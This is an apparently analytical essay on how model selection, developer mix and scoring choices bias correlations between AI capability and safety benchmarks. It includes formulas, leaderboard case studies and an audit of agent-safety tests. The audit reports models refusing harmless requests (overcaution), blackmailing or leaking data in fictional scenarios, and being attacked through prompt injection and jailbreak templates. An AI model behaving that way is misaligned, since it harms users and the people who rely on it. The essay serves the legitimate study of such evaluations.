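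A researcher who tests all 75 released models sees a clear trade-off between capability and safety, although nothing in the training produced one. The trade-off comes from how the company selected models for release, so it appears even though the researcher adjusted for nothing and left out no available model. Leaderboards, API access and rules about valid output can have the same effect if both properties affect which models are included.

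The correlation of −0.5 describes a real trade-off for a buyer who has to choose among the 75 models, because the less capable ones on sale are all safe and half of the capable ones aren't. But it is a mistake to conclude from it that safety training reduces capability, or that the company's next version will be less safe if it is more capable.

(Collider bias can also arise inside a model. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) describes how a model can learn a false association because of the way somebody selected its training data. That is a separate problem from the choice of models in a panel.)

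### A formula for selection on two metrics

For scores on a continuous scale, suppose every candidate model has a selection score, and only models with high selection scores get into the panel. Let r be the correlation between the two metrics among all candidates, and let a and b be their correlations with the selection score. Let k be the fraction of the selection score's variance that selection removes. Before selection, the two metrics and the selection score each have a variance of 1.

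The part of the first metric's variance that goes with the selection score is a². Selection shrinks this part to a²(1 − k), so the metric's total variance falls to 1 − ka². In the same way, the second metric's variance falls to 1 − kb². The covariance of the two metrics falls from r to r − kab. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation in the panel:

r′ = (r − kab) / √[(1 − ka²)(1 − kb²)]

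This is exact if the scores are normally distributed. Keeping the top half of candidates then gives k = 0.637, and keeping the top tenth gives k = 0.831.

Now suppose that the selection score is the sum of the two metrics. This is compensatory selection, because strength on one metric can make up for weakness on the other. Each metric has a correlation of √[(1 + r)/2] with the sum. If the metrics are independent, a² = b² = ab = 0.5, and keeping the top half gives

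r′ = (0 − 0.318) / (1 − 0.318) = −0.47

| Correlation among all candidates | Top half by the sum | Top tenth by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.71 |
| 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Selecting on one metric lowers the correlation much less than selecting on the sum. Keeping the top half by one metric lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.33. Selecting on the sum has a larger effect because kab is large, and a positive correlation becomes negative whenever kab is larger than r. With selection on the sum, this happens to any positive correlation below 0.47 when half of the candidates remain, and to any below 0.71 when a tenth remain.

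Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, studied the same effect with 1,000 simulated job applicants. Two test scores correlated at 0.50 among all applicants, but at only 0.05 among the half with the highest sum of the two. When one score had three times the weight of the other, the correlation fell to 0.13, and with ten times the weight it fell to 0.25. When the two scores were weighted equally but a third, unrelated score was added to the sum, it fell to 0.20. Selection therefore distorts a correlation most when it depends only on the two metrics and weights them equally.

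They also had real data from medical and dental schools in Belgium, which admitted about 30% of applicants using a combined score. Among the 1,787 students, a science test and a test of cognitive ability correlated at only 0.13, which is surprisingly low for such tests. Their estimates for all applicants fit the formula, which gives 0.13 when r = 0.46, a = 0.88, b = 0.61 and k = 0.72. The usual correction for range restriction, which assumes that only the ability test affected admission, would have raised the correlation only to 0.16.

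Downey used SAT scores from about 1,400 people in a national survey. Their mathematics and verbal scores correlated at 0.73. The table shows the correlation among people whose total scores were above various minimums.

| Minimum total score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 700 | 0.69 |
| 1000 | 0.39 |
| 1200 | −0.02 |
| 1300 | −0.25 |
| 1400 | −0.41 |

A minimum of 1000 keeps roughly the top half, for which the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41. The formula is less accurate for small, high-scoring groups if one assumes a normal distribution. At a minimum of 1320, which only 95 people reached, it predicts about −0.01, but the actual correlation is −0.33. SAT sections stop at 800 points, so the best scores are closer together than they would be in a normal distribution, and selection removes about 92% of the variance in total scores instead of the 85% expected under normality. With k = 0.92,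 the formula gives −0.31. AI benchmarks also have maximum scores, so values of k based on a normal distribution may understate the effect among the strongest models.

Downey's most extreme example is a college whose students all have totals between 1200 and 1300, because better applicants go elsewhere. The correlation there is −0.84. Researchers can produce the same effect by comparing only models with similar overall scores, if the overall score includes both metrics they want to correlate. When the total is nearly fixed, a model that does better on one part must do worse on the other.

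The formula for range restriction is a special case. If the first metric alone decides which models enter, it is the selection score, so a = 1 and b = r. Writing u² for 1 − k, the share of variance that remains, gives

r′ = r(1 − k) / √[(1 − k)(1 − kr²)] = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This is the one-variable formula, and it never changes the sign of r. At the other extreme, when k = 1, every model in the panel has the same selection score. The formula then becomes the partial correlation formula, which researchers use to adjust for a third variable such as release date. Selecting a narrow band of models therefore affects a correlation in much the same way as adjusting for the selection score.

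### How the entry rule decides the sign

Compensatory selection lowers correlations, but other entry rules have different effects. Suppose a company sets separate minimums for capability and safety and releases every version that meets both. If the two metrics are independent among all versions, they stay independent among the released ones, because every released version had to meet the same safety minimum however capable it was. If the metrics are correlated to begin with, separate minimums weaken the correlation moderately. In Sackett and colleagues' simulation, two separate minimums that together removed half of the applicants lowered a correlation from 0.50 to 0.35, compared with 0.05 for selection on the sum.

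A third rule sets a safety bar that rises with capability. Suppose a company measures both properties in standard deviations from the average and releases a version only if its safety score exceeds its capability score. The selection score is then safety minus capability, so a is negative and b is positive. Weak versions can pass with safety scores that would block strong ones. If the metrics are independent, half of the versions pass, and the correlation among the released versions is +0.47. The rule can even hide a real trade-off. If the true correlation is −0.3, the correlation among the released versions is +0.19.

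The practices in the table's last column are hypotheses about how such rules might arise, because companies rarely publish enough detail to check them.

| Entry rule | Correlation between independent metrics when half remain | Where it might occur |
|---|---|---|
| High total of capability and safety | −0.47 | A company releases the version with the best overall evaluation, or a leaderboard keeps models with a high average over both kinds of test |
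| Separate minimum bars | 0 | A company requires a pass on a safety test and a minimum score on ability tests |
| Safety bar that rises with capability | +0.47 | A company demands stronger safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| Capability only | 0 | A safety study tests only frontier models |

A single practice may fit more than one row, and so bias correlations with two safety metrics in opposite directions. When a company picks the variant that wins the most votes on Chatbot Arena, it selects partly for capability. If voters also prefer careful answers, the selection is compensatory and lowers the correlation between capability and carefulness. If they dislike refusals, a weak variant has to refuse very little to be chosen, which makes the correlation between capability and refusal more positive.

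Setting a separate threshold for each metric also keeps the metrics independent only if every model faces the same thresholds. Suppose one company releases only models that score above average on both capability and safety, while another releases every model it trains. Within each company, the two metrics are unrelated. In a panel with equal numbers of models from both companies, they correlate at +0.19, because the first company's models score higher on both, on average.

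*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a separate-bar rule for choosing among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. The model was a small Tamil-language one. A checkpoint had to translate about as well as an earlier one, score at least as high at using tools, and pass every item in tests of how it described its own identity and responded to users in crisis. No checkpoint met all the conditions. The developers waived one identity item, in which the model accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, Google's model. They then chose the earliest checkpoint whose chat score was within two points of the best among the remaining checkpoints.

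That is only one small model, but the episode shows why a written rule may be a poor guide to the rule developers follow in practice. If they grant waivers more readily to their most capable versions, separate thresholds become partly compensatory, because high capability can sometimes make up for missing another threshold.

### How strong the selection has to be

Selecting models only by the sum of the two metrics is a worst case. With 20 unrelated models and no true relation between the metrics, chance alone produces correlations between about −0.44 and +0.44 in 95% of samples. If the 20 models are instead drawn from the top half by the sum, the expected correlation shifts to −0.47, and a bit more than half of studies would find a significant negative correlation. If they are drawn from the top tenth, about 96% would.

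Even mild selection matters if it acts on the sum of the two metrics. Removing only the worst 17% of candidates shifts the correlation between independent metrics from zero to −0.24, which is about one standard error for a panel of 20 models. This happens because the lowest scorers are the models that are bad at both things, and among the models that remain, a low score on one metric tends to come with a higher score on the other.

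In practice, release also depends on factors such as price, timing and competition. The next table shows what happens when capability and safety influence the selection score equally but together account for only part of its variance, with the rest unrelated to either.

| Share of the selection score due to the two metrics | True 0, top half | True 0, top tenth | True 0.5, top half | True 0.5, top tenth |
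|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.47 | −0.71 | 0.04 | −0.33 |
| 50% | −0.19 | −0.26 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 20% | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

At 20%, Berkson's bias is tiny compared with sampling error in a panel of 20 models. At 50%, it is still smaller than one standard error when half of the candidates remain, but the probability of a significant result when there is no true relation rises from 5% to about 12%. If companies choose what to release mainly for commercial reasons that have little to do with safety, sampling error is a bigger problem than Berkson's bias for most panels.

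Price and timing are rarely unrelated to capability, however. *The Price of Intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.88 between release date and capability, so choosing recent models largely means choosing capable ones. If safety does not separately affect which models are chosen, this is ordinary range restriction. If capability and safety have both improved over time, date is a common cause of both, and restricting the panel to recent models removes some of the correlation that this shared trend produces. That may help a researcher who wants to know whether the more capable of two models released at the same time is safer. But if companies delay models that fail safety tests, safety also affects release date, and selecting by date can reintroduce Berkson's bias.

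Studies in personnel psychology give some idea of how large the bias is in practice. Sackett and colleagues sorted 62 studies of job applicants and employees by whether the employer could have used both an ability test and an interview to choose people. Where this was impossible, ability and interview scores correlated at 0.19 on average. Where it was possible or certain, the average was 0.13. The difference is in the expected direction but far smaller than strict selection on the sum of the two scores would cause. If employers kept the half of applicants with the highest sums, the correlation would fall from 0.19 to about −0.30 according to the formula.

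Adding more models doesn't reduce the bias if they are selected by the same rule. Suppose again that the metrics are independent and the panel holds the top half by their sum. An observed correlation of −0.47 would have a 95% interval from −0.75 to −0.03 with 20 models. With 200 models, the interval would be −0.57 to −0.35, which looks much more convincing even though the correlation across all candidates is still zero. Even the weak bias of −0.19 from the table would usually be statistically significant in a panel of about 220 models. A larger panel reduces the bias only if the extra models were selected by a looser rule, as when Downey lowered the minimum SAT score.

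### The evidence from AI models

No published study appears to estimate how a release or listing rule changed a correlation between two metrics of AI models. Research on hidden selection has looked at other quantities. Xu and colleagues estimated how much luck inflates a top score, and Yang and Chen asked when the margin between two listed models is still good evidence. Yang and Chen also note that the leaderboards they audited don't provide complete logs of private candidates. Without such logs, outsiders can't estimate the release or listing rule that companies used.

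The closest data concern capability tests and a selection that a researcher made on purpose. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, computed the effective dimensionality of several sets of benchmarks, roughly the number of separate abilities that a set distinguishes. For m benchmarks, it is

m / [1 + (m − 1) × average squared correlation]

so it equals 1 if all the benchmarks correlate perfectly and m if they are unrelated. On the six benchmarks of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, it was 1.88 for all 458 models and 2.86 for the half with the highest average scores. Wang's explanation is that overall capability dominates the differences among all models, while other differences become visible at the frontier.

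Keeping the models with the highest average is also compensatory selection, which lowers correlations in any normally distributed population. To see how much of the change this could explain, we can convert Wang's figures back into typical correlations (the square root of the average squared correlation) and compare them with what the formula predicts. The last column assumes that every pair of benchmarks in a set has the same correlation.

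| Benchmarks | All models | Top half by average score | Top half, predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 (6 tests) | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both versions combined (12 tests) | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| LiveBench (7 tests) | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Selection alone would produce drops about as large as those observed, and somewhat larger in two of the three cases. Selection could therefore explain these figures even if frontier models aren't fundamentally different from other models. The formula gives the same drop for the bottom half of a normal population. Wang is still right that tests agree less among the top models, which is what matters to someone choosing one of them.

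The table shows that Berkson's bias can have a large effect on AI benchmark data when selection is strong and acts directly on the correlated scores. It can't show how strongly companies select for capability and safety together. Correlations in a selected panel can also reverse for other reasons. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a reversal between a panel of 188 models and the full leaderboard of 4,576, and attributes it largely to a different mix of model sizes.

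Findings of a weak relation between capability and safety are the most open to this doubt. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone AI agents are to unsafe behaviour, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and scores on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It concludes that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety. That may well be true, but the correlation among all candidate models depends on how the tested models were selected. If they were the top half of candidates by the sum of the two scores, the correlation among all candidates would be 0.54. If they had instead passed a safety bar that rose with capability and let through half of the candidates, it would be −0.38. If capability and safety had little influence on which models were released and tested, it would be close to 0.10.

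Nobody outside the companies knows which of these cases is nearest the truth, so the formula can show how much the answer depends on the entry rule but can't supply a corrected value. The wide benchmark survey by Desai and colleagues has the same limitation, since its 53 models, though varied, are all ones that somebody chose to release.

Medicine also lacked empirical evidence that Berkson's bias was important in hospital research when Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues took up the question in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*. They looked for the bias in household surveys, which also reach people who never went to hospital. The equivalent for AI would be capability and safety scores for the model versions that companies trained but didn't release.

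## Leaderboard correlations that changed with the set of models

Two 2026 studies of capability tests each report a correlation for a small set of models and again for a larger set that includes the small one. In one study the correlation changed sign, and in the other it fell from strong to weak.

### MATH and MuSR on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard scored open models on six benchmarks, described in Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*. One of the six, MATH, requires a model to write out answers to the hardest level of problems in a collection from school competitions. Another, MuSR, uses computer-generated problems of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries, that require several steps of reasoning. The model picks its answer from two to five options.

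In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao found a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between the two over 188 models with public scores for every subtask. The 95% interval ran from −0.71 to −0.54. Over all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.50. All fifteen pairs of benchmarks correlated positively in the full set, but six pairs were clearly negative in the subset:

| Model writes an answer | Model picks an option | Correlation, 188 models | Adjusted for model size |
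|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | MuSR | −0.64 | −0.63 |
| MATH | GPQA | −0.34 | −0.58 |
| IFEval | MuSR | −0.31 | −0.61 |
| IFEval | GPQA | −0.27 | −0.57 |
| MATH | BBH | −0.21 | −0.02 |
| IFEval | MMLU-Pro | −0.15 | −0.48 |

(IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about format. BBH is a mixture of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.)

Sha and Zhao computed the narrow interval by resampling the 188 models, so it could not account for models missing from the subset. A panel of 188 unrelated models is large enough to detect a correlation of 0.2 reliably, and on Fisher's scale the full leaderboard's correlation lies nearly 18 standard errors from the subset's. The gap would still be more than five standard errors if similarities within model families made the 188 models equivalent to only 20 unrelated ones. The subset therefore can't plausibly be a random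 draw from the leaderboard.

The choice of models also affects how well a combined ranking can represent both tests. Sha and Zhao prove that if two tests correlate at r, no positively weighted average of them can correlate with both at more than √[(1 + r)/2]. In the subset this limit is 0.42, so a combined ranking would represent at least one of the tests poorly. On the full leaderboard the limit is 0.87, so it is hardly a problem.

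Some correlations changed little between the two sets of models. The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro was 0.96 in both sets, and ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 in seven subpopulations of the leaderboard.

### Can model size explain the reversal?

Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to a different mix of model sizes, and call it a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation holds within each of several groups but disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose three small models score 10, 20 and 30 on one test and 30, 20 and 10 on another. Three large models score 50, 60 and 70 on the first and 70, 60 and 50 on the second. The correlation is −1 within each group but +0.71 over all six models, because the large models do better on both tests.

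Model size may explain why the correlations changed. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that size affects scores so strongly that statistical estimates of a model's "general ability" can measure mostly size. The two panels also cover different ranges of model size. At least 161 of the 188 models have 14 billion parameters or more, while the leaderboard includes models with less than one billion.

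But size could explain the reversal only if MATH and MuSR were also negatively correlated among models of similar size on the full leaderboard. Within the subset, the correlation is −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. Across the 3,502 models of known size on the full leaderboard, however, it is still +0.32 after adjustment for size, and the correlations for the other fourteen pairs also stay positive. Sha and Zhao also report a positive correlation between MATH and MuSR in all seven subpopulations, some of which they formed by size.

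Adjusting for size narrows the gap between the two panels only from 1.14 to 0.95, so most of the reversal must come from something else. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that selection or training style may contribute, but they also advise people choosing among models of 14 to 35 billion parameters to expect models that score higher on MATH to score lower on MuSR. That pattern holds across the 111 models in their subset, but their results for the full leaderboard give no reason to expect it outside that subset.

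### Selection, training style and scoring

A bit of algebra helps with the other candidates. If two tests are on the same scale, as ranks are, then

r = (variance of the sum − variance of the difference) / (variance of the sum + variance of the difference)

A correlation of +0.50 means that the sum of a model's two scores has three times the variance of their difference. At −0.64, the sum has only about a fifth of the variance of the difference. Compared with the whole leaderboard, the 188 models have more similar totals, more uneven scores, or both.

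Selection could make the totals more similar. Sha and Zhao describe their subset of 188 models as all those with public subtask scores, and say that it over-represents well-known models. Availability can't fully explain why the subset is so small, because Kearns collected BBH subtask scores for 4,395 of the same 4,576 models. Whether a model was missing from Kearns's data had no visible relation to its size, date or performance. Sha and Zhao needed subtask scores for all six benchmarks, but it is unclear why this stricter condition would leave so few models.

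Selecting for high scores also doesn't easily change a correlation from +0.50 to −0.64. If the 188 models were those with the highest combined MATH and MuSR scores, the selection formula for normally distributed scores would give a correlation of about −0.45. Choosing well-known models would have a weaker effect. To reach −0.64, selection would have to pick models with nearly equal totals, or combine with something that makes models' scores more uneven across the two benchmarks.

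Training style might produce the negative correlations. All six negative pairs combine a written-answer test with a multiple-choice test. Only eight of the fifteen pairs are mixed in this way, and six pairs chosen at random would all be mixed about once in 180 tries. That figure overstates the evidence, since the pairs aren't independent and the pattern was noticed only after the fact. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a similar split. In an analysis that fitted a single general ability to the leaderboard's scores, IFEval was still negatively related to GPQA and MuSR, and positively related to MATH.

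Chat training could produce such a split. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the post that launched the leaderboard's second version, notes that IFEval favours chat models and that Llama-3-70B's GPQA score fell from 19.67 as a base model to 4.92 after chat training. A panel with many base models and their chat versions would then contain many models that do relatively well on one of these benchmarks and poorly on the other.

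The scoring of MATH is another possible cause. The leaderboard originally accepted an answer only if the model introduced it with a set phrase copied from examples in the prompt. In SandInTheDunes's forum thread *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the leaderboard's staff explained that chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 gave good answers in the wrong format and so got zero for most of them. A curated subset would include well-known, capable models like these.

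Hugging Face later replaced the scorer and re-evaluated all 3,751 models then on the leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the average score rose by 4.66 points, but Qwen models' scores more than doubled and DeepSeek models' almost tripled. The leaderboard included these corrections when it closed in March 2025 with 4,576 models. Sha and Zhao don't state whether the subtask scores for their 188 models predate the change. If the scores do, the two correlations differ in the version of MATH as well as in the set of models.

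None of this settles the matter, but a few checks would:

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of sizes | Draw many sets of 188 models from the leaderboard with the subset's mix of sizes | Most sets have a negative correlation |
| Selection of similar totals | Draw sets with the subset's spread of total scores instead | Most sets have a negative correlation |
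| Training style | Compute the correlation separately for base and chat models in the subset | It is near zero or positive in both groups |
| Old MATH scoring | Recompute the subset's correlation with corrected scores | It becomes positive |

The last check seems the best place to start because it is the easiest, requiring only the names of the 188 models and scores that are already public.

### Adding closed models to an open-weight panel

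*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models generate scientific hypotheses. In the static setting, a model reads a fixed set of papers and proposes a hypothesis. In the active setting, it gets only the name of a research field and a tool for searching the literature. Three language models grade each hypothesis from 1 to 10 on qualities such as originality and feasibility.

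The correlation is between a model's static score and its gain, which is its active score minus its static score. A positive correlation means that models with higher static scores tend to benefit more from doing their own search.

| Panel | Models | Correlation | 95% interval for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 28 | 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.85 |
| Plus five Gemini models | 33 | 0.57 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
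| Plus 25 OpenAI and Anthropic models | 58 | 0.31 | 0.06 to 0.53 |
| Plus five frontier models from 2026 | 63 | 0.18 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

(One of the 28 "open-weight" models, Mistral Medium 3.1, is in fact available only through an API.)

The first result had passed some demanding checks. Mo and colleagues resampled whole model families and got an interval of 0.56 to 0.85. When they left out any one family, the correlation stayed between 0.67 and 0.76. It stayed at 0.70 when they measured static scores and gains on separate halves of the research fields, so that noise in one couldn't affect the other. The correlation among the five Gemini models alone was 0.88, which looked like a successful replication. These checks gave good evidence about open-weight models, but they didn't predict the correlation after 25 more closed models were added.

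Mo and colleagues limit their headline claim to the open-weight models and report the wider panels in an appendix, although their abstract states the finding without that limit. They tentatively suggest a ceiling effect, in which the strongest models already do so well in the static setting that the graders have little room to reward an improvement. They say they can't distinguish this from a real breakdown of the relation.

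They also published both scores for all 63 models, so the correlation can be computed for other subsets. The best open-weight model has a static score of 5.32, and 24 of the 35 closed models score higher. The correlation is 0.52 among the 39 models, open and closed, at or below 5.32, and −0.46 among the 24 above it. The gain therefore tends to rise with ability up to a point and then shrink, as expected with a ceiling effect.

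But I wouldn't put all of it down to a ceiling, and neither should a reader of the table.

The graders do give marks above 6.90, the highest static score, since award-winning papers rewritten as hypotheses averaged 7.71. Of the six models with static scores above 6.5, five are OpenAI's, and all five did slightly worse with search. The sixth, Claude Opus 5, gained 0.25 from a static score of 6.89. With so few developers at the top, it is hard to tell a ceiling from something particular to OpenAI's models.

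Mixing open and closed models also lowers the correlation by itself. The published 0.31 matches the table if the five frontier models are Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models. The correlation is 0.47 among the other 30 closed models and 0.70 among the 28 open ones, both higher than the combined 0.31. The combined figure is lower because the closed models have higher static scores on average (5.45 against 4.66) but smaller gains (0.17 against 0.34). This is a mild form of Simpson's paradox, and adjusting for open or closed status raises the correlation from 0.31 to 0.54.

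How much a correlation changes with the set of models also depends on the variables chosen. The static and active scores correlate at 0.90 over the 28 open-weight models and at 0.88 over all 63, so the two settings rank models similarly in either panel. The gain is the difference between these two closely related scores, so a modest change in how they relate can greatly alter its correlations.

The main difficulty for studies limited to open-weight models is that their data can't show where a trend changes among stronger models. The 28 models showed a fairly steady upward trend, which stopped just beyond the strongest of them. Ren and colleagues also used only open-weight models. Their correlations may well hold for stronger closed models, but results from open models alone can't establish that.

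### From capability metrics to alignment metrics

Neither study measured safety or honesty, so neither shows how often correlations between alignment metrics change with the set of models. But the arithmetic is the same whatever the scores measure, and there are reasons to expect correlations between alignment metrics to change more easily.

Capability tests usually have a solid positive correlation. By the formula above, a correlation of +0.5 changes sign only if the variance of the models' totals falls by more than two-thirds while the variance of their differences stays the same. For a correlation of +0.1, a fall of about 18% is enough. Desai and colleagues found that correlations between safety tests are often that weak, so a much smaller change in the set of models could reverse them.

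The difference between open and closed models may also matter more for safety, because a company that serves a model through an API can add filters that a downloaded model lacks. In the test of scientific ideas, one Anthropic model's safety filter rejected three biomedical fields outright, so Mo and colleagues averaged that model's scores over the remaining fields. This affected under 1% of the added data. But in a test of harmful biology requests, the same filter could determine the model's whole score, or remove the model from the panel if the researchers treat blocked requests as missing.

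## An audit of agent-safety benchmarks whose correlations changed as models were added

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published an audit of four safety tests for AI agents, which is the source of the table of 18 models used in earlier sections. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent can rely on a single safety score, which makes sense only if other safety tests would rank the candidates in roughly the same order. They added models in stages and reported the early correlations beside the later ones, so the audit shows how correlations between alignment metrics can change as more models are included.

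### The tests and the models

The original panel has 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers. OpenAI made six of them. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen team made three each, DeepSeek and Amazon two each, and Anthropic, Google and Cohere one each. Few of the tests cover all 22.

| Test | What the model has to do | Models with a score |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Label stored logs of agents as safe or unsafe | 21 |
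| InjecAgent | Use a tool whose output contains an attacker's instruction | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Respond to harmful jobs that take several tool calls | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Do tasks in a simulated Slack workspace that contains attackers' instructions | 5 |
| τ²-bench | Serve simulated retail customers | 20 |
| Misalignment scenarios | Make 100 decisions in fictional situations that tempt it to blackmail someone or leak information | 21 |
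| Jailbreak test | Respond to 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three jailbreak templates | 22 |

The first four are the audited safety tests. The other three are outside criteria that Wang and colleagues used to test what the safety scores predict. They also measured general knowledge with 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions, and averaged the two standardised results into a capability score. That score covers knowledge but not planning or tool use.

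In *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), the model judges another agent's logs, while in the other three safety tests it acts as the agent. R-Judge took 414 of its 569 logs from InjecAgent, but R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent robustness correlate at only +0.30 across 21 models, so spotting an attack in another agent's log seems to be a different skill from resisting one.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was designed to measure how well an attack works. It gives partial credit for each completed part of a harmful task and tracks refusals separately, so a jailbreak that leaves the agent incompetent doesn't count as a success. The safety score that Wang and colleagues derived from it therefore also credits agents that try to do harm and fail.

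A weak model can also appear safe on AgentDojo. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they try. Wang and colleagues drew no conclusion from their AgentDojo results because they had only five models.

As an outside measure of ordinary competence, the auditors ran 40 retail tasks from *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), a test built around conversations with a simulated user.

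### Correlations that moved

| Correlation | Smaller panel | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and misalignment safety, adjusted for capability | +0.41 (18 models) | +0.23 (25 models) |
| Capability and misalignment safety | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
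| Capability and jailbreak safety | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The correlation of −0.64 was always weak evidence for a trade-off in which models that recognise harmless behaviour are also more likely to do harm. If two metrics are unrelated, seven unrelated models still give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.64 in size about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues checked this on their own data by drawing random sets of seven from the 18 models. A quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, although the correlation over all 18 is almost exactly zero.

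The +0.02 correlation is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −0.45 to +0.48 if the 18 models are treated as unrelated. In the published table, leaving out one developer moves the correlation to as low as −0.22 (without OpenAI's six models) or as high as +0.39 (without Meta's three).

The correlation is near zero because of three models. Llama-3.1-8B, Claude-3-Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B have the three best AgentHarm scores but are among the four worst on R-Judge specificity. Without them, the correlation across the other 15 models is +0.71. That isn't evidence of an underlying positive relation, because the three were dropped for breaking the pattern, but it does show that "no relation" describes these 18 models poorly. Claude-3-Haiku may be one of the three because it is cautious in general, since it also refused 60% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous.

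Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 0.85 to 0.16. If the correlation in the target population were 0.16, fewer than 1% of random nine-model samples would have a correlation of at least 0.85. The first nine models may have differed from those added later, or the measurements may have changed. Wang and colleagues replaced the MMLU scores reported by developers with scores they measured themselves. If the 0.85 was based on the old scores, some of the fall is due to that replacement rather than to the added models.

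The choice of R-Judge score matters as much as the choice of models. Over the same 20 models, MMLU correlates at 0.16 with specificity, but at 0.71 with balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on harmless and unsafe logs) and at 0.76 with F1, the test's official score. F1 combines the share of unsafe logs that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. It gives no direct credit for recognising harmless logs. Because 52.7% of the logs are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

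F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

which beats five of the 21 models. The adjusted correlation with misalignment safety is just as sensitive. On the common panel of 18 it is +0.41 with specificity, but −0.46 if R-Judge is scored by the share of unsafe logs caught.

### Adding 19 newer models

Wang and colleagues looked most closely at the change in the correlation between capability and misalignment safety. Among the original 21 models, more capable ones tended to blackmail or leak more often. They then added newer models in two steps, using only the tests that need no tools. The correlation was +0.54 among six models from the first step and +0.01 among 13 from the second.

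The correlation's change from −0.44 to −0.16 may be due to chance, because the interval for the difference runs from −0.25 to +0.78. Wang and colleagues calculated this interval by resampling in a way that accounts for the larger panel containing the smaller one. The intervals for the separate correlations are also wide, −0.85 to +0.09 for the 21 models and −0.54 to +0.22 for the 40, so neither panel clearly shows that capability and misalignment safety are related.

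Before the second step, Wang and colleagues predicted that the combined correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The correlation fell in the predicted range, but the interval included −0.44. The prediction was also easier than it looks, because they had already seen 27 of the 40 models. The 13 new models are too few to settle the question, since their interval would run from about −0.54 to +0.56 even if those models were unrelated to one another. Wang and colleagues call all their analyses exploratory because they planned each stage after seeing earlier results and nobody else timestamped their plans.

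A different mix of developers is one possible reason for the change. Capability and misalignment safety correlate at +0.71 among five Anthropic models and +0.59 among eight from OpenAI, but at −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four from Mistral. These figures are very uncertain because each developer has so few models, but they suggest that the correlation across all models could depend on how many each developer contributes. Wang and colleagues tested this by drawing sets of 21 models from the larger panel, each with the original mix of developers. The median correlation was −0.17, so the mix alone doesn't explain the change.

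Companies can make models that are about equally capable but differ greatly in safety. Near the top of the capability scale, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Like the gap between the two equally capable phone agents described earlier, these differences don't depend on which other models are in the panel, so they are better supported than any of the correlations.

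The difference between capability's correlations with task success and with safety was much steadier. Over the 20 models with both scores, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at the retail tasks and at −0.41 with misalignment safety. The difference of about 1.0 has an interval from 0.49 to 1.48, and it stays between 0.90 and 1.16 whichever developer is left out. Wang and colleagues didn't run the retail tasks on newer models, so it is unknown whether the difference holds for them.

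### Noise in the test items

Noisy scores could also make tests disagree, especially AgentHarm, for which the audit used only 44 harmful jobs. Wang and colleagues checked this with random split halves. For AgentHarm the average correlation between halves was 0.93. A full test is more reliable than its halves, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much:

reliability of the full test = 2 × 0.93 / (1 + 0.93) = 0.96

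Every test with enough items to split this way had a reliability of at least 0.96, and R-Judge specificity had a reliability of 0.99. At those values, noise would shrink a true correlation by only about 2.5%, so a real trade-off of −0.64 would still show up as −0.62. The choice of items therefore can't explain why the trade-off disappeared.

The misalignment scenarios are less reliable. They have only two parts, blackmail and leaking, which give an estimated reliability of 0.70. Noise at that level would shrink a correlation by about a sixth. The retail tasks have no reliability estimate.

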